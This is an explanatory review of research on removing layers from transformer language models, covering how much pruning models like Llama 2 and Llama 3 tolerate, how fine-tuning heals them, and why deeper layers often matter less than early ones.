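| Models | Number of layers | Share removed when MMLU accuracy falls to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | about 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | about 35% |
| Phi-2 | 32 | about 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | about 20% |

BoolQ showed the same pattern. Healing helped only modestly on MMLU, delaying the collapse until slightly more layers were removed, but it made more difference on BoolQ. The order and number of example questions in the prompt hardly mattered.

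Gromov and colleagues found that larger and deeper models tended to tolerate bigger cuts. They suggest that deep models may simply have more layers they can do without, or that smaller models have had more training relative to their size and so are less redundant. But size and depth cannot fully explain the differences between models. Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B have the same number of layers and similar numbers of weights, yet their performance collapses after very different numbers of layers are removed.

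The loss on web text behaved differently. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gromov and colleagues divided the loss by the loss of a model that gives every token the same probability:

normalized loss = loss / log(number of tokens in the vocabulary)

A value of 1 therefore means blind guessing. Before healing, this loss rose sharply to about 1 at roughly the same cut that reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. After healing, it was close to its original level and rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed. For Llama 2 70B, this continued until at least 80 percent of the layers were gone, far past the point where the model could no longer answer MMLU questions.

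Gromov and colleagues leave open why healing smooths out the loss but not the accuracy. One likely reason is that they healed the models on text from C4, the same collection of web text they used to measure the loss. Learning to predict web text again does not necessarily restore the ability to pick the right answer in an exam. Their tests on Mistral 7B suggest this too, since a higher rank in the LoRA correction, which allows larger changes, improved the loss on C4 but lowered MMLU accuracy. They suspected that the model was fitting C4 too closely, and for three models they chose a lower rank because it gave better MMLU scores. This choice may have made the results after healing look slightly better than they would on a fresh test.

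### What healing repairs

Gromov and colleagues argue that healing mainly repairs the join, where a layer now receives unfamiliar input, and does not teach the model new knowledge. Their evidence comes from a simpler rule that needs no scores and deletes the n layers before the last one. To remove 20 layers from Llama 2 70B, this rule deletes layers 60 to 79 and keeps layer 80.

Without healing, this rule soon brought accuracy close to chance on both question-answering tests, and the loss began to climb after small cuts. With healing, it nearly matched the similarity method, which removes the block with the smallest angular distance. The similarity method kept slightly more accuracy before the collapse, while the simple rule may have delayed the collapse a little. So healing can repair most of the harm from a poorly chosen cut, at least among the deeper layers. On Llama 2 7B, removing random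 layers or the earliest ones still gave clearly worse MMLU scores than the similarity method.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Structural Scalpel*, took the idea of a damaged join literally and retrained only the two layers on either side of the cut. They found the block to remove by giving each layer a switch m between 0 and 1:

output = m × layer(input) + (1 − m) × input

At m = 1 the layer works normally, and at m = 0 the model bypasses it. A smooth function keeps m close to 0 for a window of n neighbouring layers and close to 1 for the rest. Because the function is smooth, gradient descent can move the window along the network to minimise the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the outputs of the shortened and full models on 3,000 pieces of web text.

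After healing on about 50,000 examples of instructions and answers, Llama 2 7B retained 91 percent of its average score on seven multiple-choice benchmarks with 20 percent of its weights removed, and 83 percent with 30 percent removed. Llama 2 13B retained 95 and 89 percent. These figures again include points from guessing. The results fit the view that much of the repairable damage is at the join, since all the other layers kept their old weights.

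In other studies, healing clearly did more than reconnect the layers on either side of a gap. Hinostroza and colleagues healed pruned versions of Llama 3 8B by training them for up to ten epochs on the same task they would later test. After this training, with 25 percent of the layers removed, even choosing the layers at random (averaged over five draws) was competitive with choosing them by the accuracy or cosine ranking.

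With larger cuts, the choice of layers mattered again, as the scores after healing show (0 is guessing, 100 is perfect):

| Layers removed | Accuracy ranking | Cosine ranking | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42.2 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.3 | 9.4 |

With 75 percent of the layers removed, none of the models had much ability left, and choosing layers by the cosine ranking worked no better than choosing them at random. Hinostroza and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, so all of these scores are somewhat too high. They acknowledge this and do not think it changes the comparison.

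Training on the task can add ability as well as restore it. On the eight benchmarks in Hinostroza and colleagues' main comparison, the full Llama 3 8B's accuracies without task training work out to about 55 on the same scale. The models that had lost a quarter of their layers scored around 60 after healing. If the two sets of tasks match, the pruned models outperformed the original, presumably because only they had been trained on the tasks.

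### Cutting the final layers

Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs*, found much worse results for random removal. They deleted a quarter of the layers from four models and then fine-tuned each with LoRA on general instructions, not on the test tasks. The table shows average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks, in percent:

| Layers removed | Vicuna 7B | Qwen1.5 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
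|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 59.7 | 58.9 | 63.0 |
| The final layers | 49.1 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 52.7 |
| Lowest perplexity score | 45.5 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Lowest cosine score | 39.3 | 41.9 | 49.5 | 40.8 |
| Lowest Taylor score | 29.6 | 48.7 | 50.7 | 48.0 |
| Random | 29.3 | 29.5 | 46.4 | 31.1 |

Guessing would give an average of about 31 percent on these benchmarks, so random removal left three of the four models at about chance level. The difference from Hinostroza and colleagues' results probably comes mostly from the healing data, because a model trained on the test task itself has far more opportunity to recover. Luck may also play a part, because a random choice of 8 layers out of 32 has a 44 percent chance of including at least one of the first two, where Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi found the cornerstone sublayers of Llama 3 8B.

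Deleting the final layers gave the best benchmark average on three models and came close to the best on the fourth, so Lu and colleagues concluded that elaborate scores for ranking layers are unnecessary. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage over perplexity ranking comes entirely from MMLU and its Chinese counterpart, CMMLU. MMLU accuracy was 63.4 percent after deleting the final layers, compared with 33.7 percent for perplexity ranking. On the other six benchmarks, perplexity ranking was better by about three points on average.

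Too little calibration data may also have weakened the scores. Lu and colleagues computed the cosine and Taylor scores on ten text samples of 128 tokens each. When they used 30 samples, Taylor ranking reached an average of 55 percent on Llama 3.1 8B, above the 52.7 percent for cutting the final layers.

They also tested a different healing method. They retrained only the last three remaining layers and the output head, which turns the final vector into scores for the possible next tokens, instead of adding LoRA corrections throughout the model. This raised the average of the shortened Llama 3.1 8B from 52.7 to 58.1 percent. Retraining the head alone gave 56.0 percent.

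These results also help explain why Lu and colleagues could delete the last layer, which Gromov and colleagues advise against. Men and colleagues had suggested that the feed-forward part of the last layer works as an extension of the output head. If so, a retrained head and the layers next to it could take over its function. Cutting the end of the network joins the last remaining layer to the head, so Lu and colleagues' method also retrains the parts next to the join, as *The Structural Scalpel* does.

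The comparison with LoRA is not quite fair. Retraining the head and three layers adjusts 1.18 billion weights, 75 times as many as LoRA did. Lu and colleagues also gave LoRA a learning rate of 0.00001, one-thirtieth of the rate Gromov and colleagues used for four of their seven models. On the full Llama 3.1 8B, the two kinds of fine-tuning gave almost the same result. So LoRA may need larger updates to repair a pruned model, but it isn't generally inferior. Retraining the head and three layers was still faster, taking 2.2 hours instead of 2.9, even though it adjusts more weights.

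The choice of ranking again mattered less with better healing. After healing with LoRA, cutting the final layers of Llama 3.1 8B beat cutting the layers chosen by Taylor ranking by 4.7 points. When the head and the last three layers were retrained instead, the gap was 1.1 points.

The choice of training text also mattered. Healing on Dolly, a collection of 15,000 instructions and answers, raised the average to 59.8 percent and gave an MMLU accuracy of 67.5 percent, just below the full model's 67.9. Healing on MMLU's own training questions gave an average of only 41.7 percent, and even the MMLU score was lower, at 58.9 percent. Training on a benchmark's own questions therefore doesn't always help, perhaps because training only on exam questions makes the model forget other things.

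Lu and colleagues also tried removing one layer at a time and healing after each removal. When they cut layers from the end of Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the average slightly, from 58.1 to 58.6 percent. With Taylor ranking, it lowered the average from 57.0 to 37.5 percent. They attribute the drop to the repeated training, which can make a model forget what it had learned, and recommend removing all the layers at once.

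In the final version of the paper, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) still cut the final layers and retrained the head and the last three remaining layers. They report that this method beat earlier pruning methods by 5.62 to 17.27 percent on Llama 3.1 8B and by 4.34 to 9.59 percent on Llama 3 70B.

### Removing only the attention or the feed-forward part

A layer's two sublayers have separate residual connections, so researchers can also remove one and keep the other. In models that write text, removing attention usually does less harm. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) found that dropping late attention sublayers from Llama 2 7B and 13B did much less harm than dropping late feed-forward sublayers. Removing a third of the 13B model's attention sublayers made it 18 percent faster and lowered its average performance by 1.8 percent. He, Sun and colleagues (2024) reached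 a similar conclusion in *What Matters in Transformers? Not All Attention Is Needed*.

Men and colleagues measured the same contrast in the last layer of Llama 2 7B. Deleting the whole layer raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only its feed-forward sublayer raised it to 12.35, and deleting only its attention sublayer raised it to 7.65. The last layer's unusual importance therefore comes from its feed-forward sublayer, as one would expect if that sublayer belongs with the output head.

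In *Entropy-Based Block Pruning for Efficient Large Language Models* (2025), a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, similarly retained over 95 percent of its performance after losing 12 of its 32 attention sublayers. Removing those 12 sublayers shrinks the model by only around 6 percent, because an attention sublayer has about 42 million weights and a feed-forward sublayer about 176 million. Removing eight whole layers shrinks it by about 22 percent. Removing attention sublayers can speed up the model more than it shrinks it, because attention requires more computation as the text gets longer.

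The order reverses when a language model is used for search. Such a model converts each text into one vector, and the search compares the query's vector with those of the documents. In tests described in *Making Large Language Models Efficient Dense Retrievers* (2025), removing attention sublayers from a retrieval model based on Mistral 7B left it unable to separate relevant from irrelevant documents, while removing feed-forward sublayers left this ability largely intact.

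This is probably because the model uses the last token's vector to represent the whole text. Only attention can carry information from earlier tokens to that position. Models that average the vectors of all tokens depend less on attention, because the average still includes every token.

Even the last layer may be dispensable when a language model only has to represent a text as a vector. A pruned model must produce good next-token scores to generate text, but *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) argues that it doesn't need to for this use.

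### Do the 2024 figures hold for newer models?

The points of collapse that Gromov and colleagues measured do not carry over directly to later models, because the point of collapse depends on the pruning method as well as the model. Their two Qwen models fell to chance on MMLU with about 20 percent of the layers removed. Lu and colleagues removed 25 percent of the layers from a successor, Qwen1.5 7B, and it still scored 58.0 percent, compared with 59.7 for the full model. They deleted the final layers, then retrained the head and the last three remaining layers. When they instead deleted the layers with the lowest cosine scores and healed the model with LoRA, its score fell to 24.6 percent.

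The choice of layers matters more in Llama 3 8B than it did in Llama 2 7B. Men and colleagues removed 27 percent of the weights of Llama 2 7B, choosing layers by cosine score, and MMLU accuracy fell by only 1.4 points without any healing. Hinostroza and colleagues removed 25 percent of Llama 3 8B in a similar way, and accuracy fell from 65.1 to 44.1 percent. When they chose the layers by accuracy instead, it fell only to 63.0 percent. A quarter of the layers can therefore still be removed with little loss on this test, but the cosine score no longer identifies the right ones.

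Larger models of the newer generation also tolerate moderate cuts. In *The Structural Scalpel*, Llama 3 70B kept 95 percent of its average score on multiple-choice benchmarks after losing 20 percent of its weights and being healed. Llama 2 70B withstood much larger cuts, of nearly half, on MMLU, but Lu, Li and colleagues did not look for the point at which Llama 3 70B would collapse.

All these figures come from dense models, in which every token passes through all the weights of a layer. They may not apply to models that divide their feed-forward sublayers into experts. Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi tested one such model, Mixtral, but they bypassed single sublayers, so their results don't show how many layers the model could lose.

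When a task requires a long answer, the number of layers a model can safely lose may be much smaller. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Mistral 7B could substantially lower scores in mathematics and programming. Removing one layer had little effect on their summaries of news articles from XSum, the benchmark that Men and colleagues also used, whereas losing a quarter of its layers left Llama 2 7B unable to summarize.

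Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, seem especially fragile. They normally do better when they can think for more tokens. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) tested whether this remained true after removing layers from two such models, Qwen3 8B and s1.1 7B. Qwen3 8B largely kept the benefit after losing one layer, and on one set of difficult science questions it came close to the full model or slightly surpassed it. After more layers were removed, the benefit broke down in both models. Letting a pruned model make several separate attempts at a question still helped somewhat.

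## Why do the deeper layers of language models often matter less?

Removing one of a language model's first few layers usually does far more harm than removing one from the second half, except for the last layer. This is partly because an early change passes through more layers, and because a late change is added to a vector that has already grown large in magnitude. Late layers also seem to mostly adjust the prediction for the next token and produce little that other layers build on. Researchers disagree about whether this is a sensible way to divide the work between layers or a waste of the late ones.

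### Early changes pass through more layers

Bypassing a layer removes the change it would have added, so every later layer receives a different input. Abbes and colleagues approximate the resulting rise in loss by following the missing change through the rest of the network. For layer l in a model with L layers,

necessity(l) ≈ − average of g · [ (I + J_L) … (I + J_(l+2)) (I + J_(l+1)) f_l ]

f_l is the change that layer l adds to the vector. J is the Jacobian of a later layer, a table of how strongly each entry of the change that layer adds depends on each entry of its input. The identity matrix I represents the residual path, which carries the vector forward unchanged. The gradient g measures how the loss responds to changes in the final vector. The minus sign, which Abbes and colleagues leave out, is there because bypassing layer l removes f_l.

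In the toy network from earlier, the second and third blocks have Jacobians of 0.1 and 1. The formula therefore multiplies the first block's change by 1.1 and then by 2, which gives exactly that block's necessity of 4.4.

An early change therefore has more opportunities to grow, but later layers can also shrink, rotate or cancel it. Suppose the third block halved its input instead of doubling it. Its Jacobian would be −0.5, and the first block's change would reach the output as 2 × 1.1 × 0.5 = 1.1. Bypassing the third block would change the output by 1.65, so the last block would matter more than the first. Patrawala and colleagues found that real layers do partly undo each other's changes. Abbes and colleagues describe early dominance as a structural bias, not a rule.

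The approximation is also least reliable for the early layers, because its error grows with the square of the missing change, and early layers tend to make larger changes relative to their input than late ones.

Like transformers, Mamba models have residual connections and many layers, but they carry information through the text in a running summary instead of using attention. Abbes and colleagues found high necessity at both ends of a Mamba model with 790 million weights, whereas in the transformer Qwen3 8B it was concentrated in the first layer. So having many residual layers is not enough to make the early ones dominate.

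### Normalization and the growing vector

Most current language models are pre-norm, meaning they normalize the input to each sublayer but not the residual path itself. Every sublayer therefore receives an input of standard size and, at least before training, adds a change of roughly standard size. The vector on the residual path grows longer with each layer.

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) illustrates this with a simple model in which every addition is an independent random vector of length 1. The squared lengths add up on average, so their sum has a length of about √L after L additions. After four additions, the sum has a length of 2, and a fifth at right angles to it turns it by 27 degrees, which gives a cosine score of 0.11. After 64 additions, its length is 8, and the next one turns it by only 7 degrees, which gives a cosine score of 0.008.

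A late layer could compensate by adding longer vectors. But most training recipes use weight decay, which discourages the large weights this would take, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) point out in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, argue that pre-norm is the root cause of weak deep layers. Their argument starts from the derivative of a sublayer together with its residual path:

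derivative = I + (response of the sublayer to its normalized input) × (response of the normalized input to x)

Normalization divides x by σ, the spread of its entries, so the last factor shrinks as σ grows. If σ is 2, raising one entry by 0.1 raises the normalized entry by about 0.05. If σ is 10, the normalized entry rises by only about 0.01, and the sublayer's output hardly changes. The derivative then approaches I, so differences in the input come out nearly unchanged. Since the sublayer's addition is also small compared with x, the layer nearly copies its input.

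Sun and colleagues describe the growth of the variance σ² as exponential, but their lemma only places it between linear and exponential. In the lemma, each layer multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + 1/σ. If this factor were exact, each layer would add about one half to σ, and the variance would grow with the square of the depth. An earlier analysis, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), derives linear growth. Linear growth is enough to make late layers weaker, but Sun and colleagues need exponential growth to prove their strongest claim, that layers in a very deep model end up merely copying their input.

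Measurements confirm that the variance grows. In a pre-norm model with 130 million weights, Sun and colleagues saw it reach 175 in the final layer during 10,000 training steps. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) also found that the variance accumulates with depth, while the variance of the sublayers' outputs grows only moderately.

The best evidence that normalization affects which layers matter comes from two models with 130 million weights that Sun and colleagues trained from scratch, differing only in normalization. In the pre-norm model, removing almost any single layer after the first barely changed accuracy on easy science questions. In the post-norm model, which normalizes after each addition, the early layers could be removed with little effect, but the deep ones were critical. A layer's position alone therefore can't explain how much it matters. However,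 accuracy is an imprecise measure for models this small. Even a fine-tuned pre-norm model nearly twice the size answered only 40 percent of these questions correctly, compared with about 25 percent for guessing.

BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, also lost more accuracy when Sun and colleagues removed deep layers than when they removed shallower ones. Sajjad and colleagues had found that the top layers of a smaller BERT were the most dispensable, but they fine-tuned the model after removing them. The deep layers of a post-norm model may therefore be important to the finished network, even if fine-tuning the remaining layers can easily make up for their removal.

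### Does controlling the variance help?

Sun and colleagues propose a remedy called LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the normalized input in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. The sublayers of layer 4 receive half of the usual input, and those of layer 64 one eighth. In the 130-million model, this kept the variance in the deep layers to about 25. It also lowered perplexity at every size they tested:

| Weights | Training tokens | Perplexity, pre-norm | Perplexity with scaling |
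|---|---|---|---|
| 130 million | 2.2 billion | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| 250 million | 3.9 billion | 21.92 | 20.35 |
| 350 million | 6.0 billion | 19.58 | 18.20 |
| 1 billion | 8.9 billion | 17.02 | 15.71 |

Another of their experiments shows roughly how large the noise is. When they applied the factor before the normalization, which should cancel it, perplexity in the smallest model was 26.97 instead of 26.73. The remedy improved perplexity by 0.97, four times this difference. In a model with 7 billion weights, trained on 20 billion tokens, it reduced the loss from 2.69 to 2.50. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so their gain might be different.

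Shrinking certain initial weights according to the number of layers, an established technique, provides some of the same benefit as the remedy. It lowered the smallest model's perplexity to 26.04. Using both gave 25.80, slightly worse than the remedy alone.

Lower perplexity doesn't prove that the deep layers contribute more, and the simple model of random additions predicts that they contribute less. If a sublayer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the vector grows more slowly, but the late additions become even smaller relative to it. After 64 additions, the next one would be about 6 percent as long as the vector, compared with 12.5 percent without the remedy. If the deep layers do contribute more, the increase would have to come from what they learn during training.

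The evidence conflicts on whether the remedy makes models use their deeper layers more. Sun and colleagues report that removing deep layers from their 130-million-parameter model did more damage when they had trained it with the remedy. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025), which tested the remedy independently, found no improvement on three measures of how much a model uses its later layers. If anything, the remedy concentrated computation in earlier layers. Its effect on perplexity may instead come from steadier training, since Sun and colleagues also argue that it prevents sudden jumps in the gradient.

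LayerNorm Scaling may even do harm in very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) trained networks of up to 512 layers and found that it made the loss worse beyond 96 layers, whereas ordinary pre-norm kept improving up to 256. The paper promotes a competing method, which widens the residual path instead of damping what the layers receive, but it tuned the learning rate separately for every method at every depth.

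### Late layers refine the prediction

Another explanation is based on what the layers do. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers from eight GPT-2 and Pythia models and, in separate tests, swapped neighbouring layers. After changes away from the ends of the network, the models usually kept 72 to 95 percent of their original top predictions. Disrupting the first layer was catastrophic in every model, and swapping the last two was catastrophic in some. In the middle, swapping layers did less harm than deleting them, so some neighbouring layers seem able to work in either order.

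Lad and colleagues propose that a language model works in four overlapping stages:

- **Combining tokens.** The earliest layers join the pieces of a word or name. Attention there goes mainly to nearby tokens, and one head in the second or third layer of a Pythia model specializes in moving information to the last piece of a word.
- **Building features.** The next layers work out what the words mean in context. A simple classifier that reads the model's vectors can best tell whether "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences when it reads them from layers near the middle.
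- **Forming a prediction.** From about the midpoint, the model starts to favour particular next tokens. Neurons that raise the probability of specific tokens appear here and are most common at about 85 percent of the depth.
- **Sharpening.** In the last layers, neurons that suppress specific tokens outnumber those that promote them, and the prediction becomes more certain.

Lad and colleagues tracked how the prediction develops using the logit lens, which applies the model's output head to the vector from an intermediate layer. The predictions were vague through the first half of the network, although the vectors already contained information about meaning. In the second half, the predictions came steadily closer to the final one.

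Most of this evidence shows what happens at a given depth, not what causes it, and Lad and colleagues say that the boundaries are approximate and that individual tokens may follow other routes. In an experiment that intervenes more directly, they ran each layer in a block of five twice. When the block was in the second half of the network, the final predictions became more certain, as one would expect if these layers sharpen them. Repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the network's depth also improved benchmark scores.

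The stages can explain why late layers look unimportant on multiple-choice tests. If a late layer mostly adjusts the probabilities of tokens already among the leading candidates, removing it raises the loss but rarely changes which option the model picks, as when Men and colleagues removed five layers from Llama 2 7B.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

In principle, depth allows a transformer to reason in steps. A layer can use only the results of earlier layers, so a calculation with more steps should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues looked for this pattern and didn't find it in the pretrained models they tested.

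Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 70B with ten problems from GSM8K. The first test measured how much each layer adds relative to the vector it receives. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers. Much of the first half also tended to erase parts of the existing vector, while the second half mostly strengthened what was already there.

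They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much each later layer's own contribution changed:

change in layer l = ‖c − c′‖ / ‖c‖

where c is what layer l adds in the intact model and c′ is what it adds after the skip. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what later layers added, but it affected the model's output about as much as skipping an early layer did. The late layers were important for the prediction but worked largely independently of each other.

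Csordás and colleagues also tested how much a layer's computation at earlier tokens affects later ones. They skipped the layer only at positions up to a certain point in the text and measured the effect only on the positions after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model barely mattered, except for a few near the top. What the second half computes at earlier positions therefore has little effect on later ones.

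To compare easy and hard problems, Csordás and colleagues calculated a depth score:

depth score = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

where l is the number of a layer and e_l is its effect on later layers or on the output at future positions. In a model of four layers with effects of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the score is 20/10 = 2. If the effects were 1, 2, 3 and 4, it would be 3. A problem that requires more work from late layers should therefore have a higher score.

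They calculated the score for mathematics problems of increasing difficulty from the MATH benchmark, and for questions from MQuAKE that require linking a known number of facts. The score didn't rise with difficulty or with the number of facts, though there were only 20 examples at each level. A problem that people find hard also doesn't necessarily need a longer chain of computation. The number of linked facts is a better measure of that length, so the MQuAKE result is stronger evidence.

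Individual examples supported the same conclusion. Csordás and colleagues replaced a token's vector with an uninformative average at different depths, to find out until which layer the model still needed that token. When Llama 3.1 8B was given an arithmetic problem, all the numbers remained important until about the middle layer. If the model had solved the problem in steps, the numbers for the last step should have remained important until later layers than those for the first. The result was less clear for a question that linked two facts. Models can still solve long problems by writing out the steps, because each written result becomes input for another pass through all the layers.

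To find out what a deeper model does with its extra layers, Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the vectors in each layer of Qwen 2.5 14B from those in each layer of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one halfway through the large model. They concluded that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers. But a linear map can predict most of a vector and still miss a small new part that may determine the model's answer, as the examples against the cosine score showed.

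The result also doesn't show a fixed limit of transformers. When Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, all of them used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in models trained to predict only the answers rather than the questions as well. Ordinary pretraining requires a model to predict every token, including many that nobody could foresee, and this may lead it to use its late layers to adjust probabilities. However, Csordás and colleagues examined only four problems in this way, and fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly didn't produce the same effect.

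### The last layer and the middle feed-forward sublayers

Removing the last layer usually does severe damage unless the model is retrained to work without it. Position and the growing vector can't explain this. They would make the last layer the easiest to remove, because it has no later layers to amplify its change and the vector it adds to is at its longest. The damage is severe partly because the last few layers add larger changes. Csordás and colleagues saw this in Llama 3.1 70B, and Lad and colleagues found that the output of the feed-forward sublayers grew towards the end in all 16 models they measured. Training can therefore overcome the dilution caused by a longer vector where a large late change is useful.

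In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) studied importance during training instead of in a finished model. They trained pre-norm models from scratch without feed-forward sublayers in some layers and with larger ones in the rest, to keep the total number of weights the same. The layers with larger sublayers made up 10 to 90 percent of all layers and were at the start, middle or end of the network.

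Models with enlarged feed-forward sublayers in only the middle 70 percent of layers consistently beat the standard design on several tasks. In a 40-layer model, this leaves the first six and last six layers with attention only. Restricting the feed-forward sublayers to 10 to 30 percent of the layers usually made the model worse, wherever they were placed. When 70 to 90 percent of the layers had them, the 12-layer and 24-layer models did better with those layers in the middle or at the end than at the start.

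This need not contradict the bypass tests, in which some of the earliest feed-forward sublayers were the most important and the last layer mattered because of its feed-forward part. A bypass removes a sublayer that the rest of the network has learned to rely on, whereas Ikeda and colleagues' models were trained without that sublayer and could learn the same function in other layers. A trained model may therefore depend heavily on its first feed-forward sublayer even though the first layer is not the best place for one.

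### Telling the explanations apart

Dilution by a growing vector should be gradual. In the simple model of random additions, the relative size of a layer's change falls by only about 1 percent between layers 40 and 41. Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, which fits a change in the layers' function better than it fits dilution. Lad and colleagues place the start of prediction at about the same relative depth. Repeating both measurements on checkpoints from a single training run would show whether dilution or the change in function comes first. If dilution is the cause, the vector should lengthen before the late layers specialize in prediction.

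Researchers can also separate the explanations by keeping the architecture and changing the training. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* examines models that start out shallow and gain layers during training. At both 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, these models used their later layers more than ordinarily trained models did, with or without LayerNorm Scaling. Pre-norm may therefore make deep layers likely to contribute little after ordinary training, but it doesn't make this inevitable.

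It is harder to test whether refining a prediction wastes depth. Csordás and colleagues consider it wasteful to use half of the layers to match probabilities when only the top few tokens matter in practice. Yet in their analysis of 132 open models, deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even with other aspects of scale controlled for. The pre-norm networks in *LayerRoPE* also kept improving as layers were added, well past the depth of the language models discussed here. However, deeper models usually have more weights, and better models may also differ in their training data.

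A cleaner experiment would train models of several depths on the same data with the same number of weights, then measure both their loss and how many steps of reasoning they can complete without writing out intermediate steps. If extra layers only refine probabilities, the deeper models should have a lower loss but complete no more steps.

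## Do the same layers matter for every task?

The first layer matters for nearly everything a language model does, but the importance of later layers can vary with the task. Gromov and colleagues found that their pruned models did well on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU and BoolQ, but any amount of pruning lowered scores on GSM8K and HellaSwag, which they regarded as reasoning tasks. They concluded that the shallow layers probably store and retrieve knowledge, while the deeper layers are important for higher-level computation such as mathematical reasoning.

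### Do the deeper layers do the reasoning?

When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama 2 70B, accuracy on MMLU stayed level at first, while accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag dropped immediately and kept falling as they removed more. They suggested that reasoning tasks need intermediate results, so every layer may contribute a step, whereas looking up a fact may take only some of the layers.

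However, they chose which layers to remove by how little each block changed the vector's direction. The drop therefore shows that the model needed those particular layers for GSM8K, but not that it needed every layer. Hinostroza and colleagues repeated the test on Llama 3 8B with two rankings. Removing layers by cosine score produced the same pattern as in the original study, with the largest drop on GSM8K. When they instead ranked layers by accuracy on the task's own training questions, HellaSwag accuracy was still above 75 percent after they removed seven of the 32 layers, and GSM8K accuracy hardly changed after they removed two.

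The two studies also removed layers differently, so this comparison changes two things at once. Gromov and colleagues removed blocks of neighbouring layers, while Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time. Some of the differences shrank in a further comparison of the two procedures, but the choice of score still affected the result.

Reasoning does not need every layer, at least in Llama 3 8B, but GSM8K tolerates fewer removals than HellaSwag or MMLU. HellaSwag is a doubtful test of reasoning, since the model only has to pick the most plausible of four continuations. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* that HellaSwag accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B depends mainly on the early layers. Removing one early layer lowered accuracy by up to 30 points, while removing a middle or late one made almost no difference.

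The GSM8K result also doesn't show where the necessary layers are, because the accuracy ranking could select layers at any depth for removal. Locating them requires removing single layers and comparing the effects across tasks.

### Maps of layer importance

Hinostroza and colleagues drew such maps for OLMo and Mistral. For OLMo, they used ten datasets: web text, three collections of instructions with answers, and six benchmarks with fixed answer options. The effect of removing a layer often differed greatly between datasets. Removing layer 14 lowered OLMo's accuracy by about 41 percent on MathInstruct, a collection of math problems, but by only about 1 percent on CodeAlpaca, a set of programming tasks. Removing layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25 percent and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6 percent.

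Tasks also differed in how much they depended on the layers overall. Throughout Mistral, removing a layer tended to matter less for MMLU than for BoolQ. MMLU, which many of the best-known pruning results use, may therefore be unusually insensitive to layer removal.

Maps of the cosine score look much the same for every dataset. He, Sun and colleagues concluded from such maps in 2024 that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task. But a layer can turn vectors by similar angles on two tasks even if only one of the tasks needs the change.

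Hinostroza and colleagues compared the two kinds of map by putting both scores on a common scale and calculating how much each OLMo layer's score varied across the ten datasets. The accuracy score varied significantly more than the cosine score. Some of that variation is probably noise, because accuracy depends on a limited number of questions, while the cosine score averages over every token. Scoring the layers separately on two halves of one dataset would show how much of it is noise. But noise is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 41 percent against 1 percent.

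Some layers matter for almost everything. In OLMo, layers 8 and 16 stood out across the datasets.

### Using one task's ranking for another

If each task had its own set of important layers, a ranking made for one task would be of little use for another. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this by removing 25 percent of Llama 3 8B, without healing, after ranking the layers by accuracy on different calibration data. The table shows accuracy in percent:

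| Benchmark | Full model | Ranked on its own training questions | Ranked on ARC-Easy | Ranked on C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 81.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 56.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 36.7 |
| HellaSwag | 78.9 | 71.5 | 73.6 | 60.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.8 | 44.0 | 43.6 | 33.8 |
| PIQA | 81.3 | 79.1 | 78.5 | 72.6 |
| Winogrande | 73.6 | 73.8 | 71.6 | 60.1 |
| BoolQ | 82.0 | 84.0 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
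| MMLU | 65.1 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 28.5 |
| Mean | 69.99 | 67.49 | 63.18 | 50.23 |

The ranking from ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions, transferred well to five of the other benchmarks, which averaged 63.7 percent with it and 63.6 percent with their own rankings. These five test science, physical common sense and the meaning of sentences, so the same layers can be removed for quite different multiple-choice tasks.

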